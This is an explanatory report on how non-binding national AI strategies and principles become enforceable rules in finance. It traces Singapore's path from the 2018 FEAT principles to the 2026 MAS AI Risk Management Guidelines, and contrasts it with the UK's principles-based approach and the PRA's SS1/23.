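# How non-binding national AI strategies become enforceable sector rules

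## What national AI strategies are and what makes a rule enforceable

A national AI strategy sets out a government's goals for artificial intelligence across the country, including research funding, training, and the use of AI in public services. It usually also states values that developers and users should respect. In 2017, Canada published what is widely regarded as the first one. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) found that 95 of the 205 UN member and non-member states had a strategy by the end of 2025. A strategy by itself creates no legal duties for firms, so a bank or hospital that ignores it breaks no law. In some countries and sectors, requirements that an authority can enforce came later, but it is seldom obvious whether the strategy influenced them.

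Faveri and Bhasin also coded the contents of 74 strategies that they could obtain in English. Support for national research appears in 71 of them, and ethical use of AI in 68. Human rights appear as a goal in only 23, and a focus on legislative and regulatory efforts in fewer than 30. The coding records only whether a theme is present, so a single sentence on ethics counts as much as a chapter. Even so, it shows that most of the strategies endorse ethical AI without focusing on legislation or regulation.

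The values are often set out in a separate principles document, which lists what AI should be (fair, transparent, accountable) but sets no penalty for ignoring the list. Strategies and principles documents are both soft law, meaning norms that create expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce. Private firms also write soft law, such as frontier commitments, which are public but voluntary safety promises by developers of the most capable AI models.

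Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes the largest early count of this material. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University identified 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36 percent. About 30 percent publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and even that figure overstates enforcement, because "mechanism" here covers staff training and internal committees as well as outside verification. *Soft law 2.0*, a fuller account of the same database, counts 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, together 79 percent of the total. More than half of the programmes came from the United States, Europe or international organisations, while sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia contributed the fewest.

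The database stops before most national strategies existed, so it is only a starting point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is more recent, but it counts individual provisions instead and covers only general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). None of the twenty jurisdictions hosts a developer at the technical frontier, which leaves out the United States and China. Only 22 percent of the provisions recorded are in binding law.

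### One principle, applied to one lender

A principle can demand little of a firm, as an example from Singapore shows. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. They fit on a single page of FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, which reprints them in full. Under the first fairness principle, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups "unless these decisions can be justified".

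Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups and approves 600 from one and 450 from the other. Judged by approval rates, the second group is at a disadvantage. The lender replies that its model treats applicants with the same predicted risk of default alike, and that the second group contains more high-risk applicants. Both descriptions can be true. The principle does not specify which measure applies, how large a gap is too large, or whom the lender must convince that the gap is justified, so an inspector would have to devise a test before finding a breach.

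Other lines on the same page are easier to check. Under one, an appropriate internal authority should approve the use of AI in decisions, and an inspector could ask to see the approval. But a lender without that approval faces no consequences. The OECD's catalogue entry for the *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency* describes them as foundational principles for firms "to consider".

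Vague wording like Singapore's is common. In *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, Qiu and Cheng (2026) ran word counts on 47 international normative documents, mostly declarations, recommendations and industry standards, and then read the key passages in context. Discrimination comes up in 34 of the 47, but most of the texts treat it in general terms, with modifiers such as "harmful" or "unjust" instead of criteria that anyone could apply. Qiu and Cheng attribute this partly to grammar, because drafters prefer nouns to verbs. "The lender must protect applicants' data" states who is responsible, while "the protection of data" leaves that out, so governments and companies that disagree about who should do the protecting can all sign it. Qiu and Cheng conclude that such phrasing helps build surface agreement but undermines enforcement later. Their evidence for the wording is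 solid, but the effect on enforcement is their interpretation, since they did not study how any of the texts were applied in inspections or court cases.

### From statement to enforced rule

The label "soft law" is too coarse to track how a principle becomes enforceable. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, sorted 41 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that which of them count as soft law depends on the theory of law one starts from. Three practical questions are more useful: whom does the text bind, on what legal basis, and what can the authority do about a breach? The answers place a text on a five-step scale, shown here with the fairness principle rewritten for each step. The lending examples are invented.

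| Step | Whom it binds, and on what basis | What the authority can do about a breach | Fairness in lending at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Nobody | Nothing | A government lists fairness among its values for AI |
| Guidance | Nobody; an authority explains good practice | Nothing on the strength of the text | A regulator publishes a method for comparing approval rates between groups |
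| Supervisory expectation | Supervised firms in practice, through the supervisor's general powers | Inspect more closely, lower a rating, ask for remedies | Examiners ask for the comparison and mark down lenders that have none |
| Binding rule | The firms that a statute, regulation or legally binding notice covers | Fine, order, restrict or prosecute | Lenders must run the comparison every year and report large gaps |
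| Enforced rule | The same firms, on the same basis | The authority has used those powers | A regulator fines a lender that skipped the comparison |

A president or cabinet can instruct ministries to regulate AI. The instruction may well bind the ministries, but it does not bind a lender until a ministry acts on it.

A text low on the scale can still influence later ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes Japan's 2019 principles for human-centric AI as non-binding, with no direct penalty mechanism, but also lists later strategies and business guidance that drew on them. The top step depends on a public record, but supervisors often settle matters with firms in private, and a rule that every firm obeys produces no cases. An empty record of penalties is therefore weak evidence that a rule is not being enforced, although a record that stays empty long after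 known breaches is hard to explain any other way.

### How a guideline bites without being law

Outsiders most often misjudge the supervisory expectation, the step in which a sector regulator states what firms should do without making a rule. A sector regulator is a public authority with legal powers over one field, such as banking, insurance or medicine. According to Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*, regulations and directions from Singapore's financial regulator are mandatory, and breaking them is a criminal offence. Breaking one of its guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty.

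A bank that ignores a guideline still takes a risk. According to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, how well an institution observes the guidelines may affect the authority's overall risk assessment of it, and an authority that is not satisfied may require additional measures. Draft guidelines on senior managers' responsibilities worked in a similar way, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. They supplemented the existing rules, and the authority could still take supervisory action against an institution that missed the outcomes they set out.

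Supervisory guidelines get their force from the supervisor's continuing relationship with the bank and from powers that have nothing to do with AI. The supervisor decides how often to inspect the bank and how high to rate its risk, and it grants licences and can attach conditions to them. Under the international Basel standards, it can also require a weaker bank to hold more capital than the minimum, which costs the owners money every year. A poor answer to an examiner's question about AI can affect any of these decisions. The bank can seldom identify which paragraph of the guidelines counted against it, but it complies anyway. In October 2026 the Singapore authority issued guidelines of this kind on AI risk for all financial institutions, with requirements that take effect in 2027 and 2028, as Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records.

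A firm with no supervisor, such as a software company that needs no licence and expects no inspection, can treat the same guideline as advice.

### Model risk management

Much of the AI supervision in finance relies on an older discipline, model risk management. It consists of the controls a financial firm keeps over the quantitative models it uses: an inventory, testing, independent validation and approval. US bank regulators published guidance on it in 2011 and replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from using a model.

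For example, a bank that uses a credit-scoring model to estimate how likely each applicant is to default enters the model in its inventory with enough information to understand the risks. The developers test it on borrowers and time periods that they did not use to build it. People with the expertise and independence to object then validate it, normally before first use. They check whether the design and data make sense and compare forecasts with results. If the model gives 10,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default each, about 200 should default; if 400 do, the bank has to adjust the model, rebuild it or limit its use. Regulators call this scrutiny "effective challenge", and it requires reviewers with enough standing to get the model changed. Monitoring continues after launch because the economy and the applicants change. These steps are more extensive for a model behind a large loan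 book than for a minor one, and a model bought from a vendor also needs validation.

Anyone trying to enforce an AI principle can build on this existing process. The files, the reviewers and the examiners who read the files are already in place, so a fairness check can be added to the validation report. Someone has to prompt that addition, because the validation just described tests whether the model predicts default well, and a model can do that while consistently putting one group at a disadvantage.

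The 2026 text also shows how a regulator can give up leverage. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so by the three questions above it is guidance rather than a supervisory expectation. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, withdraws that office's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and announces an upcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

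### Six routes from principle to rule

A route is the way a principle reaches a rule. Six are plausible, and a single country can use several at once.

The shortest route is for the regulator to draft the principles itself. Because it both writes principles such as "fairness" and inspects firms, it can tighten the wording when it learns how firms apply them. But the principles cover only its own sector, and nothing obliges it to go beyond guidance. Alternatively, central government writes the principles and hands them to regulators, who apply them using legal powers they had before AI became an issue. This route depends heavily on whether regulators have a legal duty to take the principles into account, because without one a busy regulator can ignore them.

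A central government can also order agencies to act by a deadline. The deadline makes failure visible, but someone still has to care about it, and the next government can cancel the order. Where many regulators share a field, as in a federation, they can draft a model text together, which each then adopts under its own law. The text binds no firm until a regulator adopts it, and each regulator may change it.

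Statute can make AI rules enforceable in two ways. First, regulators or courts can interpret existing law to cover AI. For example, a ban on discrimination in lending applies to a loan refusal whether a clerk or a model produced it. This requires neither new legislation nor an AI strategy. Second, a legislature can pass a general AI law that applies across sectors, as the European Union did in 2024. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to the ethics guidelines that an expert group drew up for the EU in 2019.

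Most of these routes rely on existing authorities. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the governing bodies they mapped have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. Newer bodies are often weaker. Almost every model-evaluation body in their sample was created without the power to act on its findings.

### Whether the strategy caused the rule

A rule that follows a strategy did not necessarily result from it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of a similar mistake in studying how policies spread between countries. Without an explicit timeline, they write, an analyst may see influence where governments responded independently to the same events. Three tests help to distinguish influence from independent action.

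The first test of whether a strategy led to a rule is timing, because it is easy to check. A rule that came before the strategy cannot have resulted from it. Coming after the strategy is only weak evidence of a link, because 95 countries have strategies, many of them years old, and almost any new AI rule in those countries will come after one.

Citation is more informative. If the rule, or the regulator's official explanation of it, gives the strategy as a reason, someone involved at least knew of the strategy. Drafters also cite government policy out of courtesy, so it matters where the citation appears. A rule that adopts a strategy's definitions or list of duties shows more influence than one that only mentions the strategy in its preamble. Schwab and colleagues made a similar distinction when they sorted legal provisions, separating those that operate on a risk specific to general-purpose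 AI from those that mention such AI only as context. The absence of a citation is evidence against influence, but it is not conclusive, since a regulator may prefer to base a rule on its own statute, where a court will look for authority.

The hardest and most telling test is whether the rule was already being drafted before the strategy was published. Regulators with long-standing mandates also act on complaints, failures at a firm or routine updates of older guidance, so they might have written the same rule without the strategy. Consultation papers, earlier versions and work plans from before the strategy's publication provide the evidence. If a draft already existed, the strategy can at most have sped it up or changed its contents, and comparing the draft with the final rule will show how much changed.

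## Singapore: from ethics principles to supervisory guidelines for finance

Singapore's financial sector is a good case for these tests because one regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), wrote the principles, organised the trials, drafted the guidelines and published dated documents along the way. MAS started in 2018 with a single page of principles. In October 2026 it issued guidelines that its supervisors will apply to banks, insurers and all other financial firms. The process took eight years, even though a regulator that drafts its own principles takes the shortest of the six routes.

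| Date | Event | Place on the outcome scale |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | MAS issues the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency) | Guidance |
| November 2019 | The government publishes its national AI strategy; MAS announces the Veritas testing project | Statement (the strategy) |
| February 2022 | The Veritas consortium publishes test methods and a toolkit | Guidance |
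| 2023 | MAS and industry partners begin Project MindForge on generative AI | None |
| December 2024 | MAS publishes good practices from its review of banks | Guidance |
| 13 November 2025 | MAS opens a consultation on draft Guidelines | Draft |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a toolkit written with 24 firms | Guidance |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the Guidelines on AI Risk Management | Supervisory expectation |
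| 7 October 2027 and 2028 | The Guidelines take effect in two stages | Supervisory expectation |

### Principles and trials

MAS wrote the FEAT principles with the firms that would use them. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS's chief data officer, David Hardoon, and PrimePartners co-founder Hsieh Fu Hua chaired a committee of senior industry figures that worked on the principles. Financial institutions, technology providers and academics also commented. Hardoon called the principles "a significant first step".

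The 14 principles apply to "AIDA", the authority's abbreviation for artificial intelligence and data analytics. Nine concern the firm's own conduct, such as reviewing its models regularly and keeping the board aware of how it uses them. The other five concern customers, such as letting them appeal against a decision or get an explanation of the data behind it. In the full text that FIGI reprints, none of the 14 contains "must" or "should". They describe in the present tense what a well-run firm does, and firms can decide how closely to follow them.

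Through Veritas, MAS tried to turn those descriptions into tests. It brought together a consortium of financial and technology firms, which had 27 members by February 2022. That month, the consortium published five white papers and an open-source toolkit, according to a MAS release carried by Mondo Visione. These included a checklist for firms to use while developing software and a method for assessing fairness, in which a firm defines its system's fairness objectives, identifies the personal attributes involved and looks for unintentional bias.

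Under the Veritas method, the lender with unequal approval rates still has to choose which measure of fairness applies, but it must do so in advance and in writing, and then assess the system against that measure. An examiner can read the file and ask why the lender chose that measure and whether the system satisfies it, without having to invent a test. In 2022, though, no lender had to produce such a file.

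### From a review of banks to a draft

The Veritas methods suited systems that make decisions about people, such as credit scoring. They were less suited to generative AI, which spread quickly from late 2022, because a bank may use it to summarise documents or draft replies without making decisions about anyone. MAS responded in 2023 with Project MindForge, in which banks and technology companies studied the risks of generative AI in finance.

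In 2024 MAS changed its approach and examined what banks were already doing. It treated AI as part of model risk management, and on 5 December it published an information paper on the good practices it had found, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems and rating the importance of each. PwC's *FS Regulatory Updates* (2025) told clients that financial institutions "are encouraged to reference the good practices", so the paper was still guidance. But it gave MAS evidence from supervised banks in ordinary operation, which Veritas, as a project with volunteers, could not provide.

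The draft Guidelines of 13 November 2025 repeated much of the information paper. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), a copy of the official announcement, lists four areas: oversight of AI risk management; the main systems, policies and procedures; controls over the AI life cycle; and the capabilities and capacity a firm needs to use AI. MAS now called the contents its "supervisory expectations".

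*MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Linklaters, described the draft as generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but said its detailed controls were "likely to require major compliance uplift exercises". ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms in Asia, wrote that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and financial stability.

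MAS published instructions for meeting the guidelines before it had finalised them. On 20 March 2026, while still reviewing responses to the draft, it released a toolkit by the MindForge consortium, which by then comprised 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other participants. The toolkit consists mainly of a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice. As FF News reported, the handbook's four sections match those of the draft, and a supplement of case studies records what individual firms tried and learned. Four days later the banks' association published a separate handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* summarises both this handbook and the toolkit.

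### What the Guidelines contain

The Guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. Identical requirements would be hard to justify across so broad a scope, so MAS scales them to the risk. Under the draft, according to Mondaq, a firm that integrates AI into its business would need comprehensive measures, while one that does not would need only basic policies. A branch or subsidiary of a foreign group could rely on its parent's framework. A bank that approves loans with AI would therefore have much more to do than a small fund manager whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists proportionality as one of the four key expectations in the final version.

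Tan reported in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026) that the board and senior management should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities. This includes deciding how much risk the firm will accept and setting policies and procedures to match. If a system goes wrong, directors will find it harder to shift responsibility to the technology department.

In the draft, MAS also expected firms to identify where they use AI, keep a current inventory of those uses, and assess how material the risk of each one is. The assessment covers the possible impact on the firm and its customers, the complexity of the technology, and how far the firm relies on it. A complex model that rejects insurance claims without human review would score high on all three and so need stricter controls, while a simple tool that suggests meeting times would score low.

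Those controls cover an AI system from the choice of data through testing and approval to monitoring and later changes. They also cover fairness, human oversight and third-party AI. According to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, a firm would have to define what a "fair" outcome is. This step, central to the Veritas method, had moved from a voluntary white paper into a draft supervisory expectation. Finally, the firm would need staff and technology capable of carrying out all these requirements.

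The consultation changed the timetable more visibly than the substance. Linklaters noted that MAS had proposed a single transition period of 12 months after issue. In the final version, the sections on oversight and risk management systems keep that period and apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet the sections on life-cycle controls and capabilities. This order is sensible because a firm cannot match controls to risks until it has an inventory and has rated the entries. It also postpones the most expensive work, including fairness testing, by a year.

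The four areas of the draft remain as Sections 3 to 6 of the final Guidelines, but MAS presents them differently. Third-party AI is now among the four key expectations, whereas in the draft it was one topic within the life-cycle controls. MAS intends to consult the sector in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agentic AI. Tan reports that, according to MAS, respondents expressed "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach, perhaps because it leaves firms the most room.

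### One principle, from 2018 to 2026

Third-party AI is also the clearest example of a principle becoming something an inspector can check. In 2018, FEAT stated that firms "are accountable for both internally developed and externally sourced AIDA models". Suppose an insurer pays an outside company to process travel claims, and the company uses AI to pick out suspicious ones. The insurer could argue that it had bought claims processing, not a model. Even if the insurer accepted that it was accountable, the principle did not specify what it should have done before signing the contract.

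The Veritas papers of 2022 extended the testing methods from fairness to the other principles, including accountability. Their checklist was for firms to use while developing their own software, but in this example the vendor developed it. The insurer could have passed the checklist's questions to the vendor, but it had little means of making the vendor answer.

The bank review produced more practical material. MAS's 2024 information paper described banks that made up for their limited view into vendors' products by running their own tests, preparing for the products to fail and writing protections into contracts. The 2025 draft made third-party AI one of the subjects that a firm's life-cycle controls should cover. The March 2026 toolkit gave firms a handbook that follows the order of the draft.

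The final wording is broader than the 2018 wording. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), firms will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide. The insurer's argument about claims processing fails under this wording because the vendor operates the AI as part of a service to the insurer's customers.

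An examiner who visits the insurer in late 2028 can ask whether the claims tool is in the inventory, who rated its risk and how, what tests the insurer ran, and what the contract obliges the vendor to disclose, and can check whether the insurer has a document to support each answer. The word "accountable" is no more precise than it was in 2018, but the principle can now be checked because MAS added duties that produce records. The examiner still has no direct authority over a vendor that MAS does not supervise, and can put pressure on it only through the insurer.

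The principles that advanced furthest were those that fitted MAS's approach to AI as a risk for institutions to manage. Five of the 14 FEAT principles were specifically about customers, but none of the four key expectations of 2026 is. The draft did include transparency among the life-cycle controls, and FEAT remains in place beside the Guidelines. Still, customers who want to appeal against a model's decision gained less over these eight years than supervisors who want to see an institution's AI inventory.

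### Guidelines and notices

MAS has stronger instruments than guidelines. Its *Tenets of Effective Regulation* explains that MAS implements legally enforceable rules through legislation, regulations, directions and notices. A notice imposes requirements on a whole class of firms, such as all banks, and according to Baker McKenzie, a firm that breaches one commits a criminal offence. According to Mondo Visione's *Key Regulatory And Enforcement Actions Taken By Monetary Authority Of Singapore* (2025), MAS can respond to breaches of the laws it administers by issuing a reprimand, offering a composition penalty (a payment that settles the matter without prosecution), banning people from the industry, seeking civil penalties or referring the case to prosecutors. MAS cannot take any of these actions for a breach of the AI Guidelines alone.

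MAS's approach to technology risk shows how guidelines and a notice can work together. The guidelines describe good practice at length, while the short notice sets measurable limits, such as a maximum of four hours of unscheduled downtime for a critical system in any 12 months. MAS announced no matching notice when it issued the AI Guidelines. It could later add one for requirements that prove easy to define, such as keeping an up-to-date inventory. A requirement for fair outcomes would be much harder to write into a notice, because breaching a notice is a crime and firms must be able to tell in advance what counts as a breach.

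MAS can still act against a firm that falls short. It can give the firm a worse risk assessment and demand remedies. Under its outsourcing guidelines, according to Baker McKenzie, it may also contact the firm's regulators in other countries, or require the firm to change an outsourcing arrangement, find an alternative or take the service back in-house. For the insurer in the example, losing its claims processor could well cost more than a fine.

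MAS has acted in this way against DBS, Singapore's largest bank. In 2023, after repeated failures of the bank's digital services, MAS required it to hold additional capital and later barred it from making non-essential IT changes for six months. The case shows what powers MAS has over banks, but it concerned outages rather than AI, so it is not evidence of how strictly MAS will interpret the new Guidelines. No such evidence exists yet, because the first sections do not apply until October 2027.

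### What the national strategy added

Singapore's national AI strategy came out in November 2019, a year after FEAT, so it cannot have prompted the principles. It may have helped Veritas, which MAS announced the same month and presented as part of the strategy. That link probably brought the project attention and made it easier to recruit members. But the purpose of Veritas was to test FEAT, which MAS had already written.

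The influences on the Guidelines that MAS acknowledged were its own earlier work and its counterparts abroad. Baker McKenzie notes that MAS intended the draft to complement FEAT. In its statement on the final version, which Tan quotes, MAS referred to financial regulators and international bodies that were "highlighting the need to manage AI risks effectively".

MAS does not mention the strategy, but this is weaker evidence that the strategy had little influence than it would be in most countries, where it would be fairly good evidence. The chairman of MAS, Gan Kim Yong, is also deputy prime minister. A regulator whose chairman is in the cabinet does not need a published strategy to find out what the government wants, and its officials may see no reason to cite one. This makes it hard to separate the regulator's initiative from the government's.

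The most recent national policy for the sector mainly promotes the use of AI. On 18 November 2026, six weeks after MAS issued the Guidelines, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong* (2026) announced three National AI Missions for financial services: preventing financial crime, financing small and medium-sized businesses, and making transactions by AI agents safe. MAS (2026) and the Future of Finance Institute presented supporting initiatives at the same event. The mission on agents comes closest to regulation. MAS was already working with the industry on a framework of safeguards for agents in July, as Lim reported in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026).

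On this evidence, the strategy supported a process that MAS had already begun and would probably have continued anyway. There is a stronger case that FEAT shaped the Guidelines, though it was not the only influence. The inventory, the risk ratings and the controls from development to monitoring come from model risk management, which US regulators had put into guidance seven years before FEAT. FEAT mainly contributed the concern with fairness and an early statement that firms are accountable for AI they buy.

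### Was eight years too long?

A critic could point out that a lender that adopted a scoring model just after FEAT appeared will have had almost ten years before MAS expects its fairness controls to be in place. In the meantime, any customers the model treated unfairly were protected only by principles that the lender was free to ignore.

The usual defence is that the trials made the requirements workable, and it has some merit. In 2019 there was no agreed way to handle the problem of the two approval rates, so with a fairness rule MAS would have had to impose a measure or leave examiners to improvise. The rule would also have been written partly for the wrong technology. FEAT refers throughout to "AIDA-driven decisions", which poorly describes a chatbot that drafts advice for a human adviser to check. By November 2025 MAS had a tested method, a record of banks' practices and a group of firms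 ready to write the handbook.

But the defence does not explain all of the eight years. American banks had kept lists of their models for years, so MAS did not need a consortium to find out whether banks could do this. The main Veritas papers were ready in February 2022, but the draft Guidelines did not follow until three years and nine months later. Generative AI explains some of that gap, though MAS could have issued expectations for scoring models first and extended them later.

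The trials also may not have prepared the sector as a whole. Veritas had 27 members and the toolkit had 24 contributors, while the Guidelines apply to every financial institution in the country. Linklaters' prediction of a major compliance effort and firms' need for an extra year for the life-cycle controls suggest that the trials had not brought most firms close to the standard. The participants learned a good deal, and other firms can now use their handbook, though it doesn't fully replace the experience of taking part.

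The delay is therefore easier to justify for fairness testing and control of vendors' AI, which were hard problems. Firms that had to solve them from scratch under threat of a bad rating might have produced little more than paperwork. But MAS could reasonably have expected inventories, risk ratings and board oversight by about 2020, because firms already knew them from other kinds of risk. MAS is moving faster on AI agents, with an industry framework in July 2026 and a consultation due in 2027. It can do so because the Guidelines already cover agents, and any new guidance will only have to add to them.

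## United Kingdom: principles given to regulators without a legal duty

In the United Kingdom, central government wrote the AI principles and asked existing regulators to apply them, whereas Singapore's financial regulator wrote its own. The UK government set them out in a March 2023 white paper (a formal statement of policy plans), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. More than three years later, regulators still have no legal duty to take the principles into account. A bank or insurer that misuses AI can nevertheless have to pay large sums, but mostly under rules that did not come from the principles.

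### Five principles and a duty in reserve

The white paper asked regulators to apply five principles within their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the people running them should keep checking for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when a firm uses AI, and regulators should be able to find out how it reaches decisions.
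- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for each system.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to dispute a harmful decision.

Ministers left the details to regulators because the same technology carries different risks depending on how it is used. Mistakes are more tolerable in a chatbot that recommends shoes than in one that advises on medication. Data Protection Report (2023), a legal blog, predicted that regulators would turn the principles into concrete guidance within 6 to 12 months, based on existing law. It also reported that the government anticipated a statutory duty for regulators to "have regard" to the principles, but only after the first 12 months and if necessary.

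Such a duty would let a court check only whether a regulator had considered the principles, not whether it had reached the right conclusion. Suppose the financial regulator reviewed insurers' pricing models without considering whether customers could contest a price. With the duty in place, a consumer group could ask a court to review that omission. Without the duty, the group has no such ground for a challenge and can only complain to ministers or MPs.

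The government would not pursue the duty if the framework succeeded without it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The decision therefore depended on how ministers judged success, and eleven months later they were still planning to consult on how to assess the framework. Mishcon de Reya also warned that some regulators might lack the resources and AI experience to implement the framework. Parliament gave the financial regulators a new statutory objective in 2023, but it concerned the economy's growth and international competitiveness.

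### Strategies on request

In February 2024 the government replied to the consultation in a second paper, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked several regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April, offered £10 million to build their expertise, and issued guidance on applying the principles. It did not introduce the duty, arguing that a non-statutory approach was more adaptable, but promised to keep the matter under review.

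The regulators complied. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, produced a document matching each of the five principles to rules it already had. For instance, it matched accountability to its regime for senior managers, and contestability to its rules on handling complaints. In a later version, the FCA still emphasised that it was "technology-agnostic", according to Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*.

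These strategies are the clearest product of the white paper, because regulators are unlikely to have written them in that form and by that date without the request. They were useful as a list of existing powers. But ministers had asked regulators to describe their approach, which they could do without changing any requirement on firms. The strategies count as guidance at most on the outcome scale.

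The result is uneven across sectors. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". The committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates the regulators. The government had set up a central function for that purpose in 2024.

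### The missing law on frontier models

Under the white paper's design, a sector regulator can deal with a bank that uses a general-purpose model, but nobody supervises the model's developer. In its 2024 response, the government acknowledged this gap and made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations developing such systems. It set no date, saying it would legislate when it was confident that doing so was right.

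The Conservative government lost power to Labour that July. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation, and the new government's King's Speech, which lists planned laws, referred to requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. The King's Speech of May 2026 again contained no AI bill, although it proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying in September that "we should not assume" the existing framework would always be sufficient. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

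That same month, ministers tried a quicker route by tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. It could deliver part of what the frontier bill was supposed to contain, but it comes from security policy and draws little on the five principles.

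*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists measures that the UK still lacked. They include statutory powers of access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. Over almost three years, two governments had accepted the case for binding rules without putting these basic powers in place.

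### Bank models and SS1/23

In finance, the most detailed requirements relevant to AI came from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out principles for model risk management. The PRA published it on 17 May 2023, seven weeks after the white paper, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, in practice the larger ones.

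SS1/23 also has five principles, but they are much closer to a work plan. A bank should identify its models and classify them by risk, govern them, develop and use them soundly, have independent staff validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs badly. The statement defines a model broadly enough to cover AI, so a machine-learning system that scores loan applicants belongs in the bank's model inventory just as an older statistical formula does. When the bank rates the system's complexity, it should consider how far people can explain its results. It should also name a senior manager with overall responsibility for the framework, whom examiners can question if they find an unvalidated model.

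The PRA cannot fine a bank simply for departing from SS1/23, which is a supervisory expectation. But a binding PRA rule requires firms to have effective risk management systems, and a bank that ignored SS1/23 would struggle to show that it complied with that rule.

SS1/23 did not originate in the white paper, although it was published soon after it. The PRA had consulted on a draft in June 2022, nine months before the white paper, and that draft already contained all five principles. They developed from principles for stress-test models that the PRA had issued in April 2018, before the UK's national AI strategy of September 2021. The most visible change between the draft and the final version was in scope, as the PRA had proposed to include smaller banks but left them out for the time being. If the white paper had been driving the work, the PRA would have been more likely to add something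 on fairness or contestability, but neither is among the final principles.

The financial regulators' interest in AI itself goes back further. Latham & Watkins' *The AI revolution* traces it from the FCA's 2016 work on big data in insurance to its 2019 survey on machine learning with the Bank of England. The two regulators published a discussion paper on AI in October 2022, also before the white paper.

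If anything, the influence seems to have run the other way. When the government asked for strategies in 2024, the Bank could point to SS1/23 as an existing measure that served the principles. Such responses can mislead anyone evaluating the British approach, because regulators asked to show progress will naturally list what they were already doing, which then looks like evidence that the request worked.

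### Parliament sets a deadline

The FCA took longer to explain what it wanted from firms. Pressure came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the financial authorities but cannot give them orders. The committee opened its inquiry, *AI in financial services* (2025), in February 2025 and published its report on 20 January 2026. By then about three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI. The committee criticised the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

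It made three main demands. The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities. The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. The Treasury should use its powers over critical technology suppliers, which it had not yet used.

The committee published the official replies on 16 April. The FCA promised further guidance. In June, however, it repeated that it would not introduce new AI rules and would rely on existing frameworks (Plenitude Consulting, *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement*, 2026).

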